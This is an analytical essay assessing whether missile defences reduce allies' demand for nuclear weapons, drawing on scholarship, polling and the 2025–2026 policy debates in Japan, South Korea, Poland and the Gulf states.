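American protection explains Japan's lack of nuclear weapons better than missile defence does, because it was in place throughout. Samuels and Schoff argue that Japan chose to depend on the United States and to keep its own nuclear option open as insurance. Whenever the danger seemed to grow or the American commitment seemed to weaken, Japanese leaders hinted that Japan might build a bomb, and the United States offered more reassurance. This happened after China's first nuclear test and again after North Korea's.

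Around 2009, when the United States was reviewing its nuclear forces, Japanese officials reportedly gave the Americans an unofficial paper on what would make extended deterrence believable. They wanted reliable warheads, the ability to strike a range of targets, quick response, some low-yield weapons and forces that could be either hidden or displayed. More interceptors would not have supplied these qualities of a nuclear arsenal. It is unclear how senior the officials behind the paper were, although others repeated the same points to Samuels and Schoff in interviews over the next few years.

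Yet missile defence and the umbrella are hard to separate. Since 2011 the two governments have met regularly to discuss extended deterrence, twice a year when Samuels and Schoff were writing. American officials were pleased that the meetings had given Japan a better understanding of what conventional forces and missile defences contribute. American radars in Japan and joint work on the SM-3 also tie the two countries more closely. Some Japanese politicians argued that Japan could hardly let a missile fly on towards the United States if it was able to shoot it down. By Roberts's reasoning, the umbrella would be more credible if Japan helped to protect American cities in this way.

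If missile defence helped keep Japan non-nuclear, it probably did so by strengthening the alliance. That supports the claim that shared defences can reassure an ally, but not the stronger claim that a state's own defences can replace a nuclear deterrent.

Other scholars point to Japan's domestic institutions. Jacques Hymans argued in 2011 that many of them had each gained enough say over nuclear energy to block a weapons programme. The industry and science ministries divided nuclear research between them, private utilities owned reactors and fuel, and provincial governors had influence over what happened in their territory. If Japan pursued a bomb, the utilities would risk losing their foreign uranium, and companies such as Hitachi and Mitsubishi could be shut out of projects abroad. On this view, a prime minister who wanted a bomb might be unable to get one, whether or not Japan had missile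 defences.

In 2007, Llewelyn Hughes was less sure that these obstacles were decisive. He rejected the idea that Japan was deliberately hedging, but thought that a government could overcome the formal barriers and that Japan might still build a bomb. Samuels and Schoff also think the barriers can be overcome, pointing out that Japan formed armed forces, sent them abroad and began using space for defence, each time after years of insisting that it could not. They think Japan's motivation matters much more than the obstacles.

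Recent political changes partly support them. Komeito, which stopped the plan for long-range missiles in 2004, left the coalition in 2025. After only a few weeks of negotiations, the Japan Innovation Party took its place. That party wants a "realistic review" of the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country. But most of the barriers Hymans described are barriers to making a bomb, and those remain.

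Public opinion makes a nuclear programme politically damaging for any government, but it did not determine the original policy. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 despite considerable opposition from the press, business and the public. The government joined because of American pressure and its own view of Japan's interests. Samuels and Schoff conclude that leaders who changed their minds about those interests could again go against public opinion.

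These explanations can all be partly true. A bomb was unattractive because its costs were high and many actors could have blocked it, and the US nuclear umbrella made it seem unnecessary. Japan also faced no constant threat to its existence. With so many reasons not to build a bomb, Japan would probably have remained non-nuclear after 2006 even without interceptors. Interceptors would matter most if one of the other reasons became much weaker, as may now be happening with the umbrella.

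### Missile defence as a different kind of hedge

In his thesis, Shabalin asks why Japan bought missile defences even though they threatened its habit of avoiding too firm a commitment to either the United States or China. He calls this habit "hedging", in the diplomatic rather than the nuclear sense. He concludes that missile defence let Japan continue to hedge by becoming stronger, whereas it had previously kept its freedom by limiting its own military power.

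On his account, missile defence served two aims that might seem to conflict. It brought Japan's forces and arms industry closer to those of the United States, and it gave Japan better sensors, communications and command systems, which would be useful if it ever had to act more independently. Different ministries and companies could therefore support it for different reasons.

Few of those reasons depended on whether the interceptors worked. In 1998 General Tetsuya Nishimoto, Japan's most senior officer, scoffed that Patriots hit less than one missile in a million. Defence officials told a newspaper that the joint research had more to do with the importance of the alliance than with the project's feasibility. One foreign ministry official thought that even if the system failed, "the fact that Japan contributed will remain". In 2009, as North Korea prepared to launch another rocket, the Japanese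 authorities twice announced a launch that had not happened.

These remarks are strong evidence about motives. People who buy a defence mainly to please an ally are unlikely to see it as a replacement for nuclear weapons. However, Nishimoto came from the army, which gained least from the programme and had reason to criticise it, while the navy was enthusiastic. Shabalin also relies heavily on conferences attended by politicians, officials and arms companies, and claims only that these networks probably had some influence.

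Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat who later led the International Atomic Energy Agency, hoped that missile defence would reduce the importance of nuclear weapons. He wrote in the early 2000s that it could do so in theory, but that Russia and China might respond by strengthening their arsenals. He was writing about disarmament by the nuclear powers and did not suggest that missile defence kept Japan from building a bomb.

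Missile defence may have added to Japan's nuclear latency. A bomb is of little use without a missile to carry it, and Japan has never built a long-range missile. But the SM-3 research involved technologies also useful for building space rockets, including propulsion and light nose cones. Samuels and Schoff list missile defence alongside the space programme among the sources of Japan's expertise in delivery systems. The effect is probably small, since Japan already had large solid-fuel rockets. Still, a patron that helps an ally develop missile defences can also strengthen that ally's ability to build nuclear missiles.

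### When defences disappoint

If missile defence keeps Japan from wanting a nuclear bomb, a serious setback to those defences should make one more attractive. The cancellation of Aegis Ashore is a rough test of this. In 2020 some analysts argued that if defences could not keep up with the missiles aimed at Japan, the country should consider nuclear weapons instead. Although they drew the opposite conclusion from supporters of the substitution argument, they shared the assumption that defences and nuclear weapons serve the same purpose.

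The government instead moved the interceptors to ships and turned to conventional counterstrike. Samuels and Schoff had described such a policy in 2013 as one way for Japan to strengthen its deterrent while keeping the nuclear option in reserve. Missiles that can hit launchers reduce the number of warheads the interceptors must stop, and they give Japan a limited ability to retaliate. Counterstrike was the next step for a government dissatisfied with its defences, and it was politically much easier than building a bomb.

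This is a weak test, because Japan lost only a planned improvement and kept the defences it already had. Japan also cancelled the improvement because of falling boosters, not because it found that the interceptors would miss. Still, the episode shows that a country disappointed with its defences does not necessarily turn straight to nuclear weapons when it can buy other things.

Supporters of a Japanese bomb in 2020 also had to answer the objections raised in 1968. Japan's cities are as crowded as they were then, and a small arsenal might invite an attack in a crisis before it became large enough to survive one. Supporters reply that Britain and Israel are also densely populated and acquired nuclear weapons anyway. The Japanese analyst Mitsuo Takai estimated that a force able to survive an attack would need up to six nuclear submarines with 300 warheads.

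Takayuki Nishi thought that even this might be too small to deal with China, so in a 2011 conference paper he recommended that Japan continue to do without nuclear weapons and rely on missile defences. This is the closest a Japanese author in this debate comes to the substitution argument, but Nishi's recommendation was conditional on the growth of China's nuclear missile force levelling off. By most outside estimates, China's arsenal has instead more than doubled since he wrote. By his reasoning, the case for relying on missile defence is now weaker, but the case for a Japanese arsenal is no stronger, because the force it would have to match has also grown.

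### The nuclear debate of 2025 and 2026

Japan's defences are better today than they have ever been, and its leaders are talking about nuclear weapons more openly than they have for decades. In December 2025 a senior official advising Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on security caused an uproar by saying he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called nuclear weapons "one topic we cannot avoid" (Johnson, 2026, *Japan 'cannot avoid' nuclear weapons debate, defense chief Koizumi says*). He has since repeated that Japan should discuss nuclear policy without taboos.

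The immediate issue is whether to let American nuclear weapons into Japan, which concerns only the third of Sato's principles (Takahashi 2026, *Takaichi, the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, and a Strained US Nuclear Umbrella*). The government is not proposing to build a bomb. Takaichi disclosed in a 2024 book that as a cabinet minister she had objected to the promise in the 2022 strategy to keep the principles unchanged. She believes that a country relying on American nuclear weapons makes them less useful by refusing to let them in.

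At the Hiroshima ceremony on 6 August 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi said that Japan "maintains" its three non-nuclear principles. Jiji Press' *非核三原則、にじむ持論＝高市首相、安保文書改定を意識* compares this with the wording of her two predecessors, who spoke of what Japan would do "while maintaining" them. Someone close to Takaichi confirmed to Jiji that she chose her words with the coming revision of Japan's security documents in mind. In October she told parliament that there was "still room for discussion" about how the new documents would describe the principles, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026).

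A more definite plan emerged in November. Jiji Press's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) reported on the 10th that the government is considering an exception to the third principle that would allow nuclear weapons to enter Japan in an emergency. The government would write the exception into the three main security documents, which it intends to revise by the end of 2026. A draft that existed by 23 November kept the principles and spelled out the exception, according to *LDP floats nuclear-powered submarine plan, sparking concerns over Japan's remilitarization* (2026), in which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed a report from Japan's Kyodo News.

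The exception dates from 2010, when the foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, told parliament that in an emergency, Japan might not be safe unless an American ship carrying nuclear weapons made a temporary port call. He said the government of the day would then have to stake its political future on the decision and explain it to the public. Later governments accepted his statement. Earlier governments had gone further in practice, quietly ignoring the possibility that visiting American ships and aircraft carried nuclear weapons.

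The political scientist Michito Tsuruoka, in *日本非核三原則的去向*, distinguishes several steps that public debate tends to conflate. The United States considers nuclear weapons to have entered a country only when it stores them on land there. It considers a ship that calls at a port with its weapons still on board to be in transit. Many Japanese people would see no difference between the two. Okada's statement covers a port call during an emergency, but not a peacetime visit or storage on land.

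| Step | Who would own the weapons? | Where the Japanese government stands |
|---|---|---|
| An American ship brings nuclear weapons into port in an emergency | United States | Accepted as a possible exception since 2010; may appear in the new documents |
| An American ship brings them into port in peacetime | United States | Outside the 2010 exception |
| The United States stores them on land | United States | Outside the 2010 exception |
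| Japan takes part in nuclear sharing, and its own aircraft could deliver American bombs | United States | Takaichi has ruled it out |
| Japan builds its own | Japan | Contrary to the first two principles and the NPT |

Only the last step, building a Japanese bomb, would be acquisition. *Япония сказала Вашингтону нет по ядерным миссиям* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, reports that Takaichi told parliament in October that nuclear sharing based on American weapons in Japan was unacceptable. Tsuruoka thinks that only a tiny minority wants a Japanese bomb.

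Even the first step has little practical effect for now, because the United States does not carry nuclear weapons on its surface ships or attack submarines. That could change if it puts a planned nuclear cruise missile on the submarines, which often visit Japan. Washington would neither confirm nor deny which submarines carried the missile, so Tokyo would have to decide whether to accept routine visits as well as emergency ones.

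Japanese officials hope that an exception letting the United States bring nuclear weapons into Japan will make the American nuclear umbrella more effective, according to Profile's *Кабмин Японии рассматривает возможность разрешить США ввозить ядерное оружие в страну*, which relays a report by the Japanese newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun*. They would still have to agree with the United States on when the exception applies and who decides. The government does not need a new law, because Japan's non-nuclear principles rest on a policy statement and a parliamentary resolution.

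With this plan, Japanese leaders are trying to bring American nuclear weapons closer because they face a growing threat and trust the United States less. They are also buying more interceptors and missiles, but they evidently do not expect these to replace nuclear retaliation. Allowing American nuclear weapons into Japan might even make a Japanese bomb less likely, if it restored confidence in the American nuclear umbrella.

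The same draft would commit the government to decide soon whether to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. These submarines are powered by a reactor and need not carry nuclear weapons. But they can stay hidden for months, and Samuels and Schoff thought Japan might need them if it ever wanted a nuclear force at sea. Japan would still be a non-nuclear-weapon state if it built them, but the option of acquiring nuclear weapons would become more practical.

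## Why does demand for nuclear weapons persist in South Korea and Poland despite missile defence?

South Korea and Poland both operate Patriot batteries and host more advanced American interceptors, yet many people in both countries still want nuclear weapons. Missile defence does little against the attacks these countries fear most, and it does not remove doubt about whether the United States would fight for them. Most South Koreans tell pollsters they want their country to acquire its own arsenal, while Polish leaders have mainly asked to host American nuclear weapons or to come under French protection.

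### Moorman's comparison of three allies

Moorman's study is the most direct test of whether shared missile defences reassure allies. She asks the same questions about every case, so that differences in the answers may explain differences in the outcome, a method the political scientist Alexander George called structured, focused comparison. Her cases are South Korea, Japan and Poland, which all have American nuclear guarantees and hostile nuclear states nearby. She divides Poland into three periods, the last ending in March 2025, because both the Russian threat and the American plans changed.

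Moorman's questions cover four areas:

- the threat, including how severe and how close it is, and whether the interceptors could do much about it
- domestic politics, including trust in the United States and attitudes to nuclear weapons
- the defences themselves, including whether the ally helps to develop them and has a real say in how they work
- the response of adversaries, whether military, diplomatic or economic

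She took these areas from Jeffrey Knopf's earlier work on security assurances. Knopf found that a simple promise rarely persuades a frightened state to give up its nuclear ambitions. Promises work better when the two countries have close ties, the ally has a voice in joint defence, and the patron adapts its offer to the ally's situation.

The table gives Moorman's ratings. "Strong" means that a factor strengthened the ally's confidence, and "weak" that it did little or nothing for it.

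| | South Korea | Japan | Poland 2002–2009 | Poland 2009–2014 | Poland since 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of the threat | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Weak |
| Preferred strategy | Weak | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Weak |
| Trust in the United States | Weak | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Mixed |
| Fit between defences and threat | Weak | Strong | Weak | Mixed | Mixed |
| Cooperation | Weak | Strong | Mixed | Strong | Strong |
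| Adversaries' response | Weak | Mixed | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| Effect on demand for nuclear weapons | Weak | Strong | Strong | Mixed | Weak |
| Overall result | Fails | Reassures | Reassures | Reassures, narrowly | Fails |

Moorman concludes that missile defence can reassure an ally that already trusts the United States, faces a moderate threat and prefers defence to retaliation. The defences should also suit the ally's own needs, although Poland was content for years with a system that did not. She thinks missile defence alone will do little to change an ally's mind once it believes it needs nuclear weapons on its soil.

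### How much the comparison can show

The ratings support some parts of this conclusion better than others. Moorman rates the threat, the preferred strategy and the adversaries' response as "weak" in exactly the two cases where missile defence fails. Trust matches the results less well, because Poland's rating is the same before and after 2014, although the outcome changed. Cooperation was strong in the period when missile defence stopped reassuring Poland.

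With so few cases, a match can easily be luck. A factor rated "weak" in two of the five columns at random would have a one in ten chance of matching the two failures. The three factors that match also changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. After 2014, Poland faced a more dangerous Russia, heard more Russian nuclear threats and wanted more offensive weapons.

Moorman assigned all the ratings herself, knowing how each case had turned out, and she gives no rule for combining them into an overall result. She rates Poland's preferred strategy as "weak" after 2014 partly because the country was relying more on nuclear options, which is part of what she is trying to explain. She also rates missile defence's effect on nuclear demand in Poland before 2009 as "strong", although Poland then showed little interest in nuclear weapons for missile defence to reduce.

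The study also treats hosting an ally's nuclear weapons and building one's own as the same kind of demand. By that standard, even its one clear success, Japan, now looks like a less certain one, because the Japanese government is considering whether to allow American nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency.

The study's most useful evidence is the change within Poland, where interest in nuclear weapons grew as missile defence cooperation with the United States became closer. Comparing Poland with itself over time holds constant its geography and much of its history. The change is hard to reconcile with the idea that missile defence is a powerful substitute for nuclear weapons, but missile defence may still have reduced interest slightly while a growing threat increased it by more.

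### Why missile defence suits South Korea badly

Seoul has about 9.5 million residents and lies close to the North Korean border. Its most immediate threats are artillery, which interceptors cannot stop, and short-range missiles that fly too low for THAAD to hit.

The American THAAD battery is at Seongju, in the south-east, and moving it closer to Seoul would not help much. Patriot PAC-3 missiles and South Korea's Cheongung II, which works at altitudes of around 20 kilometres, can each intercept low-flying missiles over a small area. The longer-range L-SAM, which South Korea finished developing in 2024, intercepts targets above 40 kilometres, so like THAAD it is of little use against the lowest missiles.

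The United States has long wanted South Korea to join a regional missile defence network with Japan. More sensors at different angles would make missiles easier to track. But the US Congressional Research Service, cited by Moorman, judged that Seoul would benefit least because it is so close to the launch sites. Some South Koreans also object to sharing data that might help defend Japan.

South Korea built its own system, Korean Air and Missile Defense, after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. At first it avoided buying directly from the United States. The second-hand Patriot PAC-2 missiles it bought from Germany were ineffective against North Korean missiles, and its two Israeli radars often broke down. It asked for better Patriots in 2013 and 2014. Since 2016 a data link has connected the South Korean and American command centres, but neither country has direct access to the other's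 missile defences.

This wish for independence has the same roots as South Korea's nuclear programme of the 1970s. South Korean leaders have long feared that the United States might abandon them or drag them into a war. In 1994 the United States left South Korea out of its nuclear negotiations with North Korea and pledged not to use nuclear weapons against the North, which seemed to weaken its promise to defend the South. Later South Korean governments that wanted better relations with the North worried that American policy would lead to a conflict. A shared missile defence system would not remove either fear, and would make South Korea more dependent on the United States.

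South Korea also relies heavily on deterrence by punishment, with interceptors playing only a supporting part. Under a plan known as Kill Chain, it would strike North Korean launchers before they fire. It also plans to retaliate against the North's leadership with conventional missiles. A country that already expects to deter its enemy this way may see nuclear weapons as a stronger version of what it has.

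### THAAD and China's retaliation

South Korea announced in July 2016 that it would accept a THAAD battery, six months after North Korea's fourth nuclear test. China claimed that the United States would use the battery's powerful radar to watch Chinese missiles. China imposed economic restrictions on South Korea and, in the second half of 2016, suspended or postponed military exchanges with it.

China's pressure had some effect. In October 2017 the South Korean foreign minister told parliament that the government was not considering more THAAD batteries and would not join an American regional missile defence system. China is South Korea's largest trading partner, and South Korean governments have wanted its help with North Korea. An ally that buys or hosts a defence may therefore also face retaliation from a neighbour. This makes it harder for the United States to supply enough defences to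 substitute for a South Korean bomb. But it does not give South Korea a reason to choose a bomb over defences, because China would presumably react even more strongly to a bomb.

THAAD also failed to reassure many South Koreans. *Do Reassurance Measures Reassure?* (Yu and Yang, 2025) analysed how newspapers and politicians discussed THAAD and the American nuclear umbrella. Conservatives stressed the security benefits, while progressives were critical. Some South Koreans suspected that the United States was using their country for its own purposes, and many feared worse relations with China.

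Alliance theory usually holds that a patron can prove its commitment by doing something costly, but Yu and Yang argue that this works only if the ally understands the gesture in the same way. Their figures from a 2021 survey of 1,931 South Koreans suggest that political outlook affects that understanding. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that American dominance in the Asia-Pacific was in South Korea's interest. After controlling for age, income, party and other factors, agreement fell by about 0.19 points with each step towards the progressive end of a seven-point scale. The most progressive respondents therefore scored just over one point lower than the most conservative, a modest difference. The survey did not ask about missile defence.

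### What South Koreans tell pollsters

Three surveys in 2026 found majorities in favour of a South Korean nuclear arsenal.

| Survey | Date | Sample | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asan Institute | February | 1,000 | 80% | 14% |
| Seoul National University | July | 1,200 | 61% | – |
| Gallup Korea | August | 1,001 | 65% | 30% |

The highest figure comes from *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026) by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, which asked people for their opinion "about the statement that South Korea should develop nuclear weapons". In the Seoul National University survey, reported in the Korea Times' *Less than 40% of S. Koreans say unification with N. Korea necessary* (2026), support rose from 52% the year before. The university's institute warned that the result does not take account of the costs or diplomatic pressure that a nuclear programme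 would bring. The surveys differ by more than sampling error alone can explain, so wording and method probably matter. Changes within one series are a better guide than comparisons between series, and support reached a record in both the Asan and the university series in 2026.

Many South Koreans who support nuclear armament do not expect the attack that missile defence would have to stop. The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) reports that 55% of respondents in the Gallup poll saw no risk of North Korea starting a war, and 58% of them still wanted nuclear weapons. These supporters make up about 32% of the sample and almost half of all supporters. Gallup suggests that many people may see the weapons as a strategic deterrent and not expect to use them.

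In the same poll, 70% of respondents thought South Korea's armed forces were stronger than the North's (김, 2026, *우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*). Interviewers reached people by mobile phone, and only 9.5% took part, so the sample may overrepresent people interested in politics.

Distrust of the United States does not fully explain the demand either. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Asan's respondents who thought the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose from 49% to 59%. Half thought it would do so even at the risk of an attack on its own territory, and about 97% still considered the alliance necessary. Yet support for South Korean nuclear weapons also rose, from 76% to 80%.

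In *Preventive Nuclearization*, Kim and Jeong (2025) compare support for a national arsenal to the reasoning behind a preventive war, in which a state acts now because it expects to be weaker later. In the 2023 poll they analyse, this support was associated with fears about the future, particularly that American power would decline and that relations with North Korea would get worse. Of the respondents, 90% expected the United States to respond militarily to a North Korean nuclear attack, though only 34% expected it to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme takes years, so someone who trusts today's American government could still want to start one.

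If South Koreans support nuclear weapons because they worry about the future, better interceptors would not address that worry. The interceptors may work against today's North Korean missiles, but South Koreans also want to know who will supply replacements in twenty years. The evidence is only a correlation, however, and people who already want nuclear weapons may be more inclined to describe the future as dangerous.

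The increase in trust may also have been short-lived. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed* cites a report from the Korea Economic Institute of America that Donald Trump recently ordered cuts to joint military exercises, and that his administration had raised the possibility of withdrawing some troops. In the institute's survey of 1,207 Americans, 71% supported using American forces to defend South Korea against an invasion, and the same share opposed South Korean nuclear weapons.

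National control over the weapons also seems to matter. In a Chicago Council poll reported by The Japan Times (2022), 71% of South Koreans favoured developing nuclear weapons and 56% favoured hosting American ones. When asked to choose between the two, 67% preferred a national arsenal and 9% preferred American weapons. Interceptors under American command may be less appealing for the same reason.

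South Koreans are more evenly divided when the choice is between nuclear weapons and American troops. Moorman writes that most would choose the weapons, but in the survey described in The Korea Daily's *South Koreans prefer own nuclear deterrent over U.S. troops*, only 44.6% did, while 40.1% chose the troops.

### What changes people's minds

In 2025 and 2026, the Asan Institute also tested how firm this support is by asking about three possible negative consequences of acquiring nuclear weapons, one at a time.

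| Consequence mentioned | Support in 2025 | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| International sanctions | 68.1% | 63.0% |
| Withdrawal of American troops | 59.2% | 52.2% |
| Nuclear facilities and tests in South Korea | 57.2% | 54.1% |

South Korean support for nuclear weapons stayed above half under every condition, but the conditions lowered it more in 2026 than in 2025. Mentioning an American withdrawal lowered it by 17 points in 2025 and 28 in 2026. Part of the difference may come from respondents without an opinion, whom the 2026 results show separately. Overall support rose over the year while support under each condition fell, so record overall support does not necessarily mean that South Koreans have become more committed to nuclear weapons.

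Other surveys have found larger effects. In 2023, the Korea Institute for National Unification, a government research body, found that about 60% of South Koreans supported nuclear armament, but only 36% or 37% did if it would lead to sanctions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *60% of Citizens Support Nuclear Armament*. Support fell by more than 20 points, compared with less than six in Asan's survey the same year. The institute asked about several possible crises, including environmental destruction, which may have made people take the consequences more seriously.

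In its analysis of the 2025 results, the Asan Institute notes that a real nuclear programme would probably bring several of these costs at once. It also describes an experiment in which support fell when researchers specified how much income people might lose over periods of six months to six years. The institute concludes that the headline figures mainly reflect dissatisfaction with current deterrence.

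All these questions concern what the decision rule calls C, the cost of nuclear weapons. The experiments on reassurance are more relevant to missile defence. Yu and Yang extended two earlier experiments that varied what the United States offered and then measured support for a South Korean nuclear arsenal. Progressives tended to support an arsenal more when the United States made a highly credible commitment to use nuclear weapons or promised to station them in South Korea. Yu and Yang attribute this to suspicion of American intentions. An offer that reassures conservatives could therefore increase demand for nuclear weapons among other voters.

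None of these surveys varied missile defence itself. Yu and Yang studied THAAD only through newspapers and speeches. The closest evidence is an Asan poll of November 2022, in which 58.7% of respondents supported more THAAD batteries and 64.3% supported South Korean nuclear weapons. Kim, Kang and Ham conclude in *Transitioning Attitudes on North Korea* (2023) that the public does not distinguish between offensive and defensive weapons when it thinks about North Korea.

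The two figures add up to 123%, so at least 23% of respondents wanted both. Those people did not see THAAD as a sufficient replacement for the bomb. But the poll asked about each option separately, so it does not show how many of them would have dropped their support for the bomb if they could be sure of getting better defences.

### Poland's interceptors and Russia

Poland's reasons for agreeing to host American interceptors had little to do with stopping missiles. The George W. Bush administration began formal talks in January 2007, after intelligence reports that Iran might test an intercontinental missile by 2015. In August 2008 Poland agreed to accept ten interceptors, with a supporting radar in the Czech Republic. The interceptors were to have two rocket stages instead of the usual three, a version nobody had tested in flight.

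Polish leaders expected that a permanent American base would discourage a Russian attack and give the United States a stronger reason to defend Poland. They also obtained a security guarantee, help with modernising the armed forces and the promise of a Patriot battery with American soldiers. An American guarantee was especially valuable to them because Poland's European allies had failed to save it in 1939.

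In February 2007, 55% of Poles opposed the base and 28% supported it. Opponents worried about sovereignty and about Poland becoming a target. Russia threatened to aim missiles at the site and to put short-range Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, but these threats pushed the Polish and American governments closer together.

In September 2009 the Obama administration cancelled the plan and instead proposed using smaller SM-3 interceptors against Iran's short- and medium-range missiles. In one poll 56% of Poles favoured the cancellation, but politicians who had fought for the base felt betrayed. Poland still agreed in 2010 to host a land-based SM-3 site at Redzikowo, near the Baltic coast. The promised Patriot battery arrived in May 2010, about 40 miles from the border with Kaliningrad.

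Moorman regards both periods as successes because Poland wanted closer ties with the United States and got them. The two periods fit the idea that shared defences can strengthen an alliance even when they do little against the threat the ally fears. But they are poor evidence that those defences reduced demand for nuclear weapons, because such demand was not yet an important issue in Poland.

The system's weaknesses mattered more after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, since the SM-3 cannot stop short-range missiles, aircraft or cruise missiles. NATO has also kept its ballistic missile defence directed at threats from outside Europe, partly because of Russia's objections. Redzikowo is part of NATO's warning network but provides no targeting data to Poland's own air defences. It became operational in December 2023, about five years late, and came under NATO command in November 2024.

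Poland bought other defences for use against Russia. Its Wisła programme, begun in 2013, uses Patriots to stop aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles in the last part of their flight. Polish companies make and service some of the components, which gives the country more of the industrial role that Knopf thought allies valued. Moorman counts thirteen Patriot batteries in service, but that looks too high, because Poland's 2018 and 2023 contracts were for eight in total. Eight would leave most of a large country without protection from ballistic missiles.

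### Poland's interest in nuclear weapons

In 2014 Polish leaders became interested in NATO nuclear sharing, under which allied aircraft could deliver American bombs. They raised it again in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in 2023, after reports that Russia had moved nuclear weapons to Belarus.

Moorman also cites a February 2025 poll in which about 53% of Poles wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. She treats the result as support for nuclear sharing, but a national arsenal is a much bigger step. A single poll also cannot show whether support was rising, or how much would remain if people had to consider the drawbacks.

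The following month, Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that "purchases of conventional weapons, the most traditional ones, are not enough". He argued that Poland would be safer with access to nuclear weapons and also announced plans for armed forces of 500,000 people. He did not rule out a Polish bomb, but acknowledged how difficult building one would be. His government was more interested in NATO arrangements and in France's proposal to extend its nuclear protection to other European countries.

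Tusk made this speech four months after NATO took over Redzikowo and less than two months after Trump returned to office. Trump's return probably mattered more, because his administration was turning away from Europe and this revived the old fear of abandonment. An American interceptor base could not make up for doubts about the American president. Polish interest has continued since. In May 2025 Poland and France signed a treaty promising each other help in case of attack, and Levite and Dalton (2026) include Poland's president among the politicians who have spoken openly about nuclear options.

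As in Japan, closer nuclear protection by an ally might make Poland less likely to acquire its own nuclear weapons. Poland's requests are still evidence against the substitution argument, because they show that the Polish government does not think interceptors and other conventional weapons can replace a nuclear deterrent. It is looking for a second nuclear protector in case the first one fails.

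### Would demand have been higher without the defences?

Supporters of missile defence can reply that even more South Koreans and Poles would want nuclear weapons without it. The decision rule shows how this could be true. Suppose the yearly chance of attack doubles from 1% to 2%, while new defences prevent 30% of the loss. An arsenal that halves the chance of attack was worth 5 units a year before these changes. The greater threat alone would raise its value to 10, but the defences limit it to 7. Demand for nuclear weapons therefore grows, but by less than it would have without the defences.

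The rise from 5 to 7 is not enough to establish whether this happened, because the same rise would occur if the defences were useless and the chance of attack had risen to 1.4%. The reply is reasonable, but the rise in demand is therefore not evidence for it.

The timing of changes in opinion gives the reply little support. In Asan's surveys, support for a South Korean bomb fell to its lowest level, 54.8%, in 2018, the year after THAAD arrived, but the leaders of North and South Korea also held a series of friendly summits that year. Support then rose to 80% as South Korea introduced the Cheongung II and completed the L-SAM. Polish interest in nuclear weapons increased after Russian attacks and threats, and again when American policy changed. New defences seem to have made no visible difference to opinion in either country.

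Some changes in missile defence had little to do with the ally's nuclear debate, as was true of the American troop withdrawal from South Korea in 1971. These changes allow a fairer test of whether missile defence affects demand for nuclear weapons. The United States opened its SM-3 site in Romania in 2016 and the one in Poland more than seven years later. If researchers had asked the same questions about nuclear weapons in both countries before and after the Romanian site opened, they could compare how opinion changed. They would still have to account for Poland's border with Russia and its greater sense of danger.

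The United States moved Patriot batteries from South Korea to the Middle East for several months in 2025. Because a crisis elsewhere caused the move, it offers a similar opportunity to test whether missile defence reduces demand for nuclear weapons. If it does, South Korean support for a bomb should have risen while the batteries were away and fallen after they returned, but yearly polls are too infrequent to show this. The move may also have made South Koreans doubt both the American commitment and their protection from missiles, and the two effects would be hard to separate.

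Polls measure what the public wants, but neither government has started a weapons programme. Government records could show whether ministers who decided against nuclear weapons relied on missile defence in their reasoning. Proof that they rejected a bomb because they expected better interceptors would be strong evidence for the reply, but such records usually remain secret for decades.

A survey experiment would be much quicker. Researchers could randomly divide respondents into two groups, tell one about a planned improvement in missile defence, and ask both the same question about nuclear weapons. A third group could hear about the same improvement under South Korean instead of American control, which would help separate respondents' desire for protection from their desire for independence.

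If baseline support for nuclear weapons is about 65%, a study would need roughly 1,430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. A standard poll of 1,000 people, split into two groups, would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about eight points. Mentioning the withdrawal of American troops lowered support by 28 points in the 2026 Asan survey, so an effect a third as large would probably show up in a standard poll.

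## Could shared missile defences keep the Gulf states, Taiwan and northern Europe non-nuclear?

Shared missile defences alone probably can't keep these countries non-nuclear, because few of the conditions that helped in Japan exist there. Japan trusted the United States, faced a serious but not constant threat, had strong domestic opposition to nuclear weapons and could buy interceptors suited to the missiles it feared. The hardest test is the Gulf states, which came under heavy missile attack in 2026. Their defences stopped most of it, yet Saudi Arabia and some of its neighbours still looked to nuclear-armed Pakistan for protection.

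### Clinton's "defense umbrella"

In July 2009 Hillary Clinton, then the American secretary of state, said during a visit to Thailand that if Iran built a bomb, the United States could extend "a defense umbrella over the region" and do more to strengthen Gulf armed forces. She argued that Iran would then be unable to "intimidate and dominate" its neighbours, so the bomb would make it no stronger or safer (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. weighing ‘defense umbrella’*). She was trying to change Iran's decision, but the same protection might also have given the Gulf states less reason to seek nuclear weapons of their own.

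Clinton did not say whether the umbrella meant interceptors or a threat to retaliate. Dan Meridor, Israel's minister of intelligence, took her to be promising nuclear protection, and objected that the Americans sounded as if they had already accepted a nuclear Iran. Officials travelling with Clinton said American policy had not changed, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. Clinton later said she was not announcing a new policy (The National, *Clinton pledges Gulf protection*).

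Either kind of umbrella would have been hard to provide. Ilan Berman (2009) argued in *Hillary's Right About the 'Defense Umbrella'* that it would require missile defences able to stop a salvo of nuclear missiles. Even against ten warheads, a defender firing two interceptors at each would have only about a two in three chance of stopping them all.

A threat to retaliate does not require interceptors, but the Gulf states would have to believe it. Thomas Lippman, a writer on Saudi Arabia, told the Council on Foreign Relations that friendly governments should agree in advance how to respond on the day Iran tested a weapon. Otherwise, he thought, they would improvise, and a regional nuclear arms race might follow.

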